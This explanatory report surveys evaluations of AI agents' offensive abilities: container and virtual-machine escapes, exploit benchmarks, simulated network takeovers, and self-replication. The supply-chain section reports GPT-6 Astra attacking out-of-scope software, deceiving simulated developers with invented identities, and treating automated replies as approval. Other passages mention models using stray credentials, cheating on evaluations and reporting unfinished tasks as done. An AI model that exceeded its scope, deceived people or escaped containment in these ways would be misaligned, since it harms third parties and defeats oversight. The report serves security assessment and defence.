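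During development, models reached the secret by four routes that the researchers hadn't intended. Two used default login details for the virtual machine, and two used a different flaw in the same outdated kernel. The researchers closed all four. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that any test environment has to be more secure than its target, since an agent may find it easier to escape the container than to find a subtle flaw in well-checked software.

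### Claude Mythos Preview

Marchand and colleagues updated their paper within two months of publication because Claude Mythos Preview solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, less than five months after it released Opus 4.5.

The update compares this with 56% for Opus 4.5, but the same paper gives 49% elsewhere and doesn't explain the difference. The two figures most likely measure different things. The 49% is the share of all 90 runs that succeeded, while 56% would be the share of tasks solved at least once if Opus 4.5 solved ten of the 18. That fits the other numbers, since it would mean all six of the easy tasks and four of the seven at grade 3. This remains a reconstruction, because the update describes the 56% as a share of "samples", its usual word for runs. But 56% is probably the right figure to compare with Mythos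 Preview's 100%, and 49% with its average.

That average is 84%, because 14 of its 90 runs failed. The newer models also had 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget, so the improvement over Opus 4.5 reflects both a better model and a much larger budget. Comparing models that had the same large budget better shows how much the model mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 31 of its 90 runs and GPT-5.5 failed 32, so both succeeded about two-thirds of the time.

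In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the agent crashed its own sandbox with a destructive exploit, typically early in the run, and could do nothing more. Crashes also ended 20 of Opus 4.6's failed runs and 15 of GPT-5.5's. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and cut the agent off. This is reasonable for a test of escape, but a crash can still do harm. In about a quarter of the newer models' crashes, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, which on a shared host would have stopped everyone else's containers too.

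GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 scored zero at grades 4 and 5, so a tester who had only those two models might have concluded that the containers at those grades were secure, although the weaknesses were already there.

The result doesn't establish that Mythos Preview can leave a well-maintained container. The planted weaknesses were all publicly documented, some as early as 2016 and 2017, so the models' training data probably described them. The published scores come from AISI's public tasks, not its private set. The lack of intrusion detection also matters more here, because a budget of 100 million tokens allows a lot of trial and error that such detection might catch. On the other hand, the agents were simple, with no long-term memory or web search, and Marchand and colleagues think better tools might raise the scores.

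### Leaving the virtual machine

SandboxEscapeBench excludes escapes through the hypervisor, which is the minimum barrier for strong isolation under official UK advice. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an informal test of that barrier by the firm's Artem Dinaburg. He had preview access to GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, and told it to escape from the kind of virtual machine he normally used as a sandbox. The virtual machine ran on his Linux computer under QEMU and KVM, a common pair of open-source programs.

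The agent escaped three times. The host wasn't fully up to date at first, and the agent used recently disclosed flaws in its kernel. After Dinaburg installed every available update, the agent used public flaws whose fixes had not yet reached the packages for his version of Linux, or flaws that nobody had classified as security problems. He then rebuilt QEMU and the software it depends on from the latest source code, and the agent found several zero-days. It worked for hours without help and abandoned approaches that failed. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* puts the total time at roughly 12 hours, though Edera sells isolation software and has an interest in the result.

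Unlike SandboxEscapeBench, this test involved flaws that nobody had planted. It also shows that patching everything protects a machine less than it seems to. Dinaburg's machine was fully updated by any ordinary standard before the second escape, but the agent could still escape to the host because a known fix had not yet reached users.

But this test covered only one person's computer and one model, so it gives no success rate and can't show how many differently configured machines would have contained the agent. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) introduces the finding with "It won't work", which goes further than a single case supports. Trail of Bits blames the amount of exposed code in an off-the-shelf virtual machine, and points out that even a harmless feature such as a display adds more. The small virtual machines that large cloud providers use leave out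 much of that code, so they may contain the same agent better, but this test didn't include them.

### Building an exploit from a known flaw

Before a flaw can be used in an attack, someone has to turn it into an exploit, a program or input that reliably gives the attacker control. For modern software this is often the hardest part. By the spring of 2026 the public tests of this skill had become too easy. Anthropic says that when it released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to measure what the model could do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says that near-maximum scores on older tests had hidden how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

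*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 898 real flaws. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 193 are in the Linux kernel, and 185 are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to get code running with rights it should not have. The agent again proves success with a secret string. A second AI model then reads the record of the run to check that the agent used the flaw it was given. OpenAI was running its agents on this benchmark when the agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

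The kernel tasks are the most relevant to root access. The agent's code runs in a restricted sandbox inside a virtual machine, and the secret is on a disk that even root within the sandbox can't read. To get it, the agent has to compromise the virtual machine's kernel, which takes it from roughly level 1 to level 3.

Wang and colleagues first ran every task with common software defences off and without the filters that normally block such requests to commercial models. They then reran the successful cases with the defences on.

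| Model | All exploits (of 898) | Kernel exploits (of 193) | All, defences on | Kernel, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 12 | 45 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 22 | 21 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the privilege-escalation tests, Claude Opus 4.7 reached root in all 120 runs when the weakness was a bad setting or a stray password, but it built no kernel exploits from 193 flaws. Part of the gap again comes from a lack of persistence, since the model often dismissed a flaw as unexploitable early on and stopped after an average of 14 minutes. Still, in the spring of 2026, an agent could be able to take over almost any badly configured machine and have very little ability to exploit the kernel of a well-configured one.

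GPT-5.5 had a lower total than Mythos Preview but did better on the kernel. It still succeeded on only 11% of the kernel flaws with defences off, and turning them on cut that to 4%. The kernel defences included loading the kernel at a random place in memory, so that an attacker doesn't know where to find its code and data, and limiting an ordinary process's access to some kernel features. The figures with defences on are slightly low, because agents that failed a task with defences off didn't try it again with them on.

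The best possible score on *ExploitGym* is hard to determine because some of its 898 flaws may not be exploitable, and the researchers have no proven solution for most of them. An agent that fails may therefore have had an impossible task. SandboxEscapeBench avoids this problem by including only weaknesses with a working reference solution. *ExploitGym*'s approach has the advantage that an agent can't have memorised a complete solution where none exists.

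The two-hour limit matters for the strongest model, Mythos Preview, which was still adding successes well after two hours, with no clear levelling off. Opus 4.6 had nearly all its successes within 30 minutes and gained almost nothing from a six-hour limit. Across all models, including the longer runs, at least one agent succeeded on 239 flaws. GPT-5.5's successful runs took about 50 minutes and cost $23 each on average. Including failed runs, each of its 120 working exploits cost about $260, which is trivial for a company or a criminal group but far more than the $1 runs in SandboxEscapeBench.

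For containment, the agents' successes with flaws they weren't assigned may matter as much as those with the assigned ones. GPT-5.5 obtained the secret 210 times, 90 of them through a flaw other than the one it was given. Mythos Preview obtained it 226 times, 69 of them through a different flaw. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw close to the original while studying the code. Occasionally it concluded that the assigned flaw wouldn't work and searched for another by reading source code or feeding the program random inputs. An operator who fixes one flaw therefore can't assume that this will stop the agent. However, some of the targets were old versions with other flaws that were already public, so not all of these cases involved finding zero-days.

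Safeguards other than access controls also made a difference. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's standard filters back on, in 88% of cases the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before it took any action, and in the rest it did no more than look around. The filters protect against customers who ask a public product for exploits, but they don't help when a company tests its own models with the filters off, as OpenAI was doing in July.

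### Scores since the summer of 2026

Later models have scored much higher. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 42.4% on *ExploitGym*, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The best score in the original paper was 157 out of 898, or 17.5%. noze is a secondary source, and the two scores are directly comparable only if OpenAI used the same time limit and settings as the original paper. But the gap is probably too large for a different time limit or settings to explain all of it.

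noze also gives a pair of scores that help in judging tests built on old flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how far an agent can take flaws in V8, from a first crash to running its own code. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months it scored 39.0%. The new version may just be harder, but at least part of the drop presumably comes from flaws that were too recent for the model to have read about. SandboxEscapeBench has no such version among its public tasks, and its 100% for Mythos Preview could shrink in the same way.

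Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* goes further and uses no planted flaws. Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, gives agents real software and hardware with a goal to reach. Depending on the system, the agent may need to discover a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the top grade, "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the grades are at best a rough guide to what an AI finds difficult.

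These figures come closest to measuring *q*, because nobody guaranteed that there was a way in. But they cover many kinds of target, and a success need not involve gaining root or leaving a container. Real deployments can also be weaker than a carefully built challenge. In one of the products that *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* examined, the container could reach a control service on the host that required no password, so an agent there would not have needed a kernel exploit.

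*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) focuses on the kernel and includes Windows, which *ExploitGym* leaves out. Its test, KEX-bench, gives credit for five kinds of partial control over a running kernel and checks each by inspecting the kernel, so a crash or a claim of success does not count. It can therefore give credit to an agent that gets most of the way to root, where SandboxEscapeBench and *ExploitGym* would record only a failure.

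## Tests of stealing credentials and moving through a network

An agent that gains root on a host controls one machine. Most of what a company wants to protect is on other machines, and the usual way to reach them is to log in. Tests on simulated company networks measure how well agents can find credentials, use them to log in, and repeat this until they have an administrator's credentials.

### A credential in place of an exploit

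Getting past a login with an exploit takes a software flaw, the skill to use it and some luck, since a failed exploit can crash the target. An agent with a valid credential needs none of these, and software updates don't stop it because there is no flaw to fix. The owner has to notice that the credential has leaked and revoke it.

Human attackers also rely on stolen credentials. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The four were misuse of valid accounts, phishing (often used to steal passwords), attacks on public-facing applications, and attacks on remote services.

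One stolen credential rarely gives administrator rights by itself, but it can lead to them through a series of smaller permissions. For example, an account for maintaining printers might be able to log in to one server, which holds a saved password for the backup service. The backup service can read every disk in the company, including the one that stores the administrators' login data. An attacker who stole the printer account could use these permissions to take control of the company's systems. Each permission has a good reason behind it, and someone who reviewed the accounts one at a time would probably approve them all.

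A rough calculation shows how sensitive a network is to this. Suppose each account that an intruder takes over leads, on average, to *c* new ones. Starting from one account, the intruder can expect to end up with

1 + *c* + *c*² + *c*³ + … = 1/(1 − *c*)

accounts, as long as *c* is below 1. That is 2 accounts if *c* is 0.5 and 10 if *c* is 0.9. If *c* rises to 0.95, which takes one more careless permission for every 20 accounts, the total doubles to 20. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, and the intruder may spread through much of the network. Real permissions aren't scattered at random like this, and an intruder needs only one path to the right account. But the calculation suggests why a network can seem well run, account by account, and still fall to one leaked password.

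Many companies keep their accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing users, computers and permissions. According to The Stack, a technology news site, an intruder who compromises it gains access to every system and user it manages. An Active Directory administrator therefore has level 6 access to at least part of the organisation. Six agencies from five countries, led by the Australian Signals Directorate, have published guidance on 17 common techniques for attacking Active Directory. Defenders can use programs such as BloodHound to map the chains of permissions that lead to its administrators.

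The standard protection against stolen passwords is a second proof of identity, such as a physical key. In *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends a phishing-resistant form of this for all privileged users. It works better for people than for programs, because nobody is there to touch a key when a backup service logs in overnight. The credentials within an agent's reach often belong to programs, like the Artifactory credential that OpenAI's containers shared.

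### The Last Ones

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to see how far an agent could get through a long attack on its own. AISI says the network has about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in from the internet. It also has a copy of Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. To finish, it has to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database.

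The route to the database has 32 steps in nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The agent has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, use them to move between machines, and work out how unfamiliar programs operate. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours, and describes the last stage as full network takeover. But the goal is to reach the data, so a completed run shows that the agent gained whatever rights the database required, which may be less than control of every machine.

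Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. If the three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, the seven failed runs averaged about 18 each, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

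GPT-5.5 also finished three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten in May. With only ten attempts each, chance alone would put the second of two equally good models at least that far ahead more than one time in ten. But AISI also found the newer version stronger on other tests, so the improvement is probably real.

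It also needn't have been a large one. If all 32 steps are equally hard and a single failure ends the run, finishing 30% of runs requires a 96.3% chance of success at each step. Finishing 60% requires 98.4%. In a long chain, a small gain in reliability can double the number of complete attacks, and for the same reason one extra barrier that stops half of all attempts would halve it. (Agents can in fact retry a step that goes wrong, so the true figures per attempt are lower.)

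By the summer the test had become too easy for the best models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing the whole simulation, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was then about seven months old. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra attempts partly make up for a lower success rate if the defender doesn't notice the failures.

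The network in The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, so nobody notices an attack, and an agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI also put weaknesses in the network on purpose. AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. It said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

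### Industrial and hardened networks

AISI's other network at the time, Cooling Tower, was also undefended and simulates an attack on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary office IT systems, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, the newer version became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

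Well before these results, Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) wrote in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that one fault of the simpler hacking exercises AISI wanted to replace was that they represented defensive monitoring poorly. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company doing sensitive research, which has many of the protections that the earlier networks lacked. It took five months to build, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

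Zero Energy has three separate Active Directory systems, for the company's offices, its administrators and its researchers. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on each computer looks for malicious programs. The agent starts with a Kali Linux machine and a network connection but no login credentials, and nobody has planted a way in for it. It has to recover the password hash of the research network's built-in Administrator account. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that can sometimes be used in place of the password on Windows networks.

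GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault stopped one other run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. In the successful runs, the agents started with no rights on the company's systems and became administrator of one of its three directories, which is level 6 of the six levels of access for the research department.

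GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones, so a high score on an undefended network is a poor guide to performance on a hardened one. The same models' scores also varied widely between other tests. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten longer scenarios, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%.

An unintended router misconfiguration in Zero Energy let the agents forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying this amounted to starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The next version of the simulation will have two starting points, one outside the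 network and one inside.

This mistake weakens the evidence about breaking in, but it is also evidence of how hard it is to build a network with no way in. AISI built the network with SpecterOps, a security company whose staff include a co-creator of BloodHound, and the NCSC helped review its security design. They still left a hole by accident, and the models found it. In the formula for repeated attempts, 23 successes in 23 completed runs put *r* close to 100% for these two models on this network. All the runs used the same network, so they count as only one case for estimating *q*, the chance that a network has a usable hole at all. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

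But Zero Energy lacked some defences that a well-run company would have. No security team was watching or responding, and a 15-hour run would give such a team time to act if it noticed anything. AISI had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly inside the simulation's layers of virtual machines, and this may have made stealing credentials easier at some points. The systems also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards. Haigh said the result was not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, though he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

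The simulated company had no cloud services either, though most real organisations use a cloud provider to manage identities, so Zero Energy has no counterpart to Level 5. AISI has studied real cloud permissions, but as a defender. For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, its staff spent two weeks testing whether models could find misconfigurations in the institute's own cloud environment.

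The agents' starting position may be the most useful detail of Zero Energy for an operator deciding what to withhold from an agent. They began with no credentials for the company's systems, but with a connection to machines they should not have been able to reach. Within a day or two they had an administrator's credentials. Correct network isolation would have forced them to compromise the outward-facing machines first, and nobody has yet tested how much that would have slowed them.

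### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI told the agents to attack all of these networks. In September 2026 it published a test of what GPT-6 Astra does when attacking is not part of its task. The test concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that the target will later install.

Before OpenAI released the model, AISI ran the test in a simulation with no connection to the real internet and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests. The agent was assigned a legitimate security test and given a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. Its situation resembled the one that preceded some real incidents, with an assigned task, a record of failure and a tempting target outside the permitted scope.

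GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). In some runs, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The percentages match 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 runs per model. If each model did have 48 runs, the difference between those two is too large to be chance, but GPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as 6%.

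A completed attack requires both a decision to attack and the skill to carry it out, so some of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may reflect greater skill rather than more frequent attempts. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also found more unsanctioned attack activity of other kinds from GPT-6 Astra than from the two older models.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even after reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor would presumably have refused, so the rate might be much lower where someone answers the agent's questions. But many real agents run unattended, and an approval step that returns the same message to every request gives no protection.

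AISI then narrowed the written scope to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, according to Help Net Security. Punto Informatico reports that the model sometimes justified an attack by saying that it was harmless or that nobody had forbidden it.

AISI considers the test's main weakness to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently because of them. This could bias the results either way, since a model may attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real, or be more careful if it suspects a test. AISI concluded from the transcripts and from earlier incidents that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one of those incidents, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during an AISI test. The institute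 later named the model as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

OpenAI says its alignment evaluations show that GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, because OpenAI's statement covers a broad range of situations, while AISI used its knowledge of past incidents to choose a bad one. A model can break fewer rules overall and still be more likely to complete one serious kind of attack.

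Withholding root does almost nothing against this behaviour. The agent needs an account on a code-sharing site, which anyone can open, and a maintainer who accepts its contribution. If the attack works, the agent's code runs with whatever rights the target gives to the software it installs. Cutting off the network would stop an ordinary user process from trying this. AISI thinks sandboxing and monitoring may both be needed, though either could become less reliable as models improve.

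### Credentials that an agent happens to find

An agent with an ordinary task may come across a password in a settings file, a token in a log or a key in a colleague's notes. Tests like The Last Ones can't measure its propensity to use them, because stealing credentials is part of the assignment. Agents in SandboxEscapeBench used default login details, but this doesn't show that propensity either, because they were instructed to escape.

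Agents are certainly good at finding information left within their reach. In April 2026, AISI reported on OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had placed in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July, AISI added that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats on tests may well also use a stray credential, but the cheating is only weak evidence of this because using someone else's password is a different kind of act.

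There is more direct evidence for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sarah Gooding's article for the security company Socket, reviews the independent tests of the model. Plushcap's summary of the article lists credential use among the ways the model exceeded its scope in simulations, along with bypassing safeguards and proceeding without sufficient permission. This shows that the model has used credentials without authorisation, but not how often.

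To measure how often an agent uses a credential it finds, a tester would leave a working one where the agent is likely to see it and then assign a task that doesn't call for it. The result should depend heavily on whether the agent can finish the task without the credential. OpenAI's agent with the spreadsheet, for example, looked for a way around its restrictions after ordinary methods had failed. A test in which permitted methods always work would probably miss most such behaviour. The tester would also need to vary the instructions, because an agent that uses a password from a shared project file may be making a reasonable guess about what the owner wants, unless it has been explicitly told not to use it.

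Honeypot tests give a model an opportunity to do something forbidden. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a honeypot evaluation. Six days after publication, OpenAI added an explanation of how the evaluation relates to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident, and clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. The distinction matters because a model that has practised on similar situations may have learned to recognise that kind of trap without becoming more careful about credentials in general. OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

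The number of runs also limits what these tests can show. If an agent leaves the credential alone in all 300 runs, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as 1%. A company whose agents come across usable credentials in 10,000 tasks a day could see up to 100 misuses daily. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a test with 300 runs would find no misuse 97% of the time, yet the company should expect about one misuse a day.

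## Tests of replicating and obtaining computing power

Cloud providers normally give customers root on the virtual machines they rent. An agent that can pay for a virtual machine can therefore get root on it, even if its operator withholds root on every machine the company owns. The agent could also get a machine from a willing person or break into a neglected one. None of this requires root on the machine where the agent started. An ordinary user process with a network connection may be enough, provided that the agent has something to copy.

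### What the agent would copy

An agent consists of the model's weights (its parameters) and a program, often called a harness, that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. The weights can take up more than 100 gigabytes and usually need a graphics processor (GPU) to run at a useful speed. The harness is small enough to run on almost any machine.

An agent that copies only its harness still depends on the model's provider. Each copy uses an access key to send requests to the hosted model, and if the provider notices, it can stop every copy using that key by revoking the key. Copying the weights too would end this dependence, but it is much harder. A commercial model's weights are on the developer's servers, not in the container where the agent runs its commands, so root access in that container would not give the agent access to them.

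Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an agent built on one can fetch a copy of itself from a public website. A commercial model can also install an open-weight model on a new machine, but this starts a different and usually weaker agent.

### METR's threat model and first tests

METR published its rogue replication threat model in November 2024. As METR later restated it, the threat is that AI systems become able to acquire the resources they need to operate independently of people, maintain them and evade shutdown. That implies a chain of steps. The system needs its weights or access to a hosted model, then money, then machines, then working copies on those machines, and finally a way to keep the copies running when people try to stop them. (Theft can replace the money.)

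METR expected human opposition to make it hard for a rogue agent to complete all the steps of replicating and obtaining computing power. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that such an agent would face fraud-prevention teams and law enforcement. The agent would also need to be far more reliable at far more complex operations than METR expected of models in the following six months. METR also thought that test scores overstated what agents could do in messier settings. Agents that solved hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

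METR estimated that by April 2026, at worst, OpenAI's models would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert 13 hours and 25 minutes. It considered even a 50% chance on 20-hour tasks insufficient for rogue replication. The forecast assumed no sudden break in the trend and has now expired, so it can't be used to rule out rogue replication by later models.

METR first tested for this ability in 2023 and called it "autonomous replication and adaptation". In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) defined it as an agent's ability to make money, turn money into computing power, install its own weights and harness on new systems, and change strategy when one fails. They left out the ability to steal the weights because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone else leaked or stole them.

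The researchers built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to installing an open-weight model on a rented server and using a fake email to steal a consenting student's login. In the standard instructions, the ultimate goal was to "gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible". When a model refused a step, a person replaced the refusal with a promise to make a plan, because the researchers were testing ability, not willingness.

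The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, all on four simple tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing news headlines and looking up a fact on Wikipedia. One agent tried to install the open-weight model but did not save the key to its new server. On another task, the same agent had to write a script to restart its own program after a crash. It issued a command that would have shut the program down if the program had been running on the same machine. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate, but that the tests couldn't rule out replication by the next generation of models.

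### RepliBench

In April 2025, AISI broke the problem into smaller parts. Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, started from an agent replicating on the internet and worked backwards to the abilities it would need. They adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace how a system could fail. This gave them four domains:

- obtaining model weights
- obtaining resources, meaning money or computing power
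- replicating onto new machines
- persisting there for long periods

They wrote 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in all, and tested five models. (AISI's own announcement also gives figures of 65 tasks and seven models.)

According to AISI's *RepliBench* announcement, in one family of tasks the agent had to open an Amazon cloud account, including email and text-message verification. In another, it had to copy a set of weights to a different server despite security measures of varying strength. In the Recursive Replication family, the agent had to install a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then had to do the same. AISI ran everything in a sandbox and simulated payment processors, cloud providers and other outside services where it could.

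The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when AISI counted only the hardest variants. Models were good at tasks with a clear interface, such as choosing a suitable machine on a provider's website or sending cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money.

Every model failed the identity check, in which the agent had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity document. Banks and other financial companies use such checks to verify customers' identities. AISI expected the check to become much easier soon, because better image generators had come out since the test. Models also struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably and to obtain weights protected by more realistic defences.

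Some failures had little to do with ability. Models reported tasks as finished without doing anything, skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious, or refused to continue after identifying their environment as a simulation. The scores therefore probably understate what the models could do.

But pass@10 is a lenient measure. An agent that succeeds in only 6.7% of independent attempts at a task has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Ten attempts are realistic for renting a server, but less so for stealing weights from a company that investigates the first failed attempt.

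AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives a trend for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still better at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, than at the late ones, installing copies and keeping access to the machines. According to AISI, the improvement occurred "only in controlled, simplified environments", and models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would need to complete several steps in sequence while remaining undetected.

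As of 25 November 2026, AISI's list of posts included several on newer models' hacking skills but no new RepliBench scores. There are other tests of replication, such as *SOCK* (2025), which has five tasks, but the more informative results since the last RepliBench scores come from experiments that combined several steps.

### Hacking a machine and installing a model on it

Some earlier experiments tested self-replication without requiring the model to break into a machine. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the new machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues described what they believe is the first experiment in which a model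 both broke into a machine and copied itself onto it.

The agent started on a machine that held a set of model weights. A second machine ran a web application with one planted weakness. The agent received a single prompt to break into the second machine, find login credentials, and install the weights and a harness there. The run counted as a success if the installed model answered requests. In the main tests, both machines were containers on one GPU server, so root on the target was level 2 of the six levels of access.

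| Model in control | Runs without a refusal | Gained root on target | Installed a working model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

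All three Claude models gained root on these easy targets almost every time, so nearly all the improvement between them was in the steps that followed. Claude Opus 4 gained root in all 36 runs, but it moved the weights to the target in only eight and got the model to answer in two. OpenAI's models also improved, from succeeding in none of 47 runs with GPT-5 to 33% of runs with GPT-5.4.

The Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% therefore measures how well it can set up another company's model. The new agent is much less capable than the one that installed it, since Qwen3.5-122B succeeded at the same task in only 19% of its own runs. The Qwen models in the table installed their own weights.

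The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, which were sometimes the majority. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33% to 15%. But Air and colleagues found Qwen's refusals inconsistent and say that rewording the task could avoid them. Anyone with an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse.

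The researchers then tested whether copies could make further copies. They rented four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and planted a different weakness in each machine except the first. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and did not intervene again. The model broke into the second machine, became root and installed itself there, and the new copy did the same on the third. A copy was working on the fourth machine 2 hours and 41 minutes after the start.

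This is one completed chain, which doesn't establish a success rate. If this model succeeded at each of the three steps 33% of the time, as it did in the container tests, it would complete the chain about once in 27 tries. In a separate series, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The researchers started each later step from a copy known to work.

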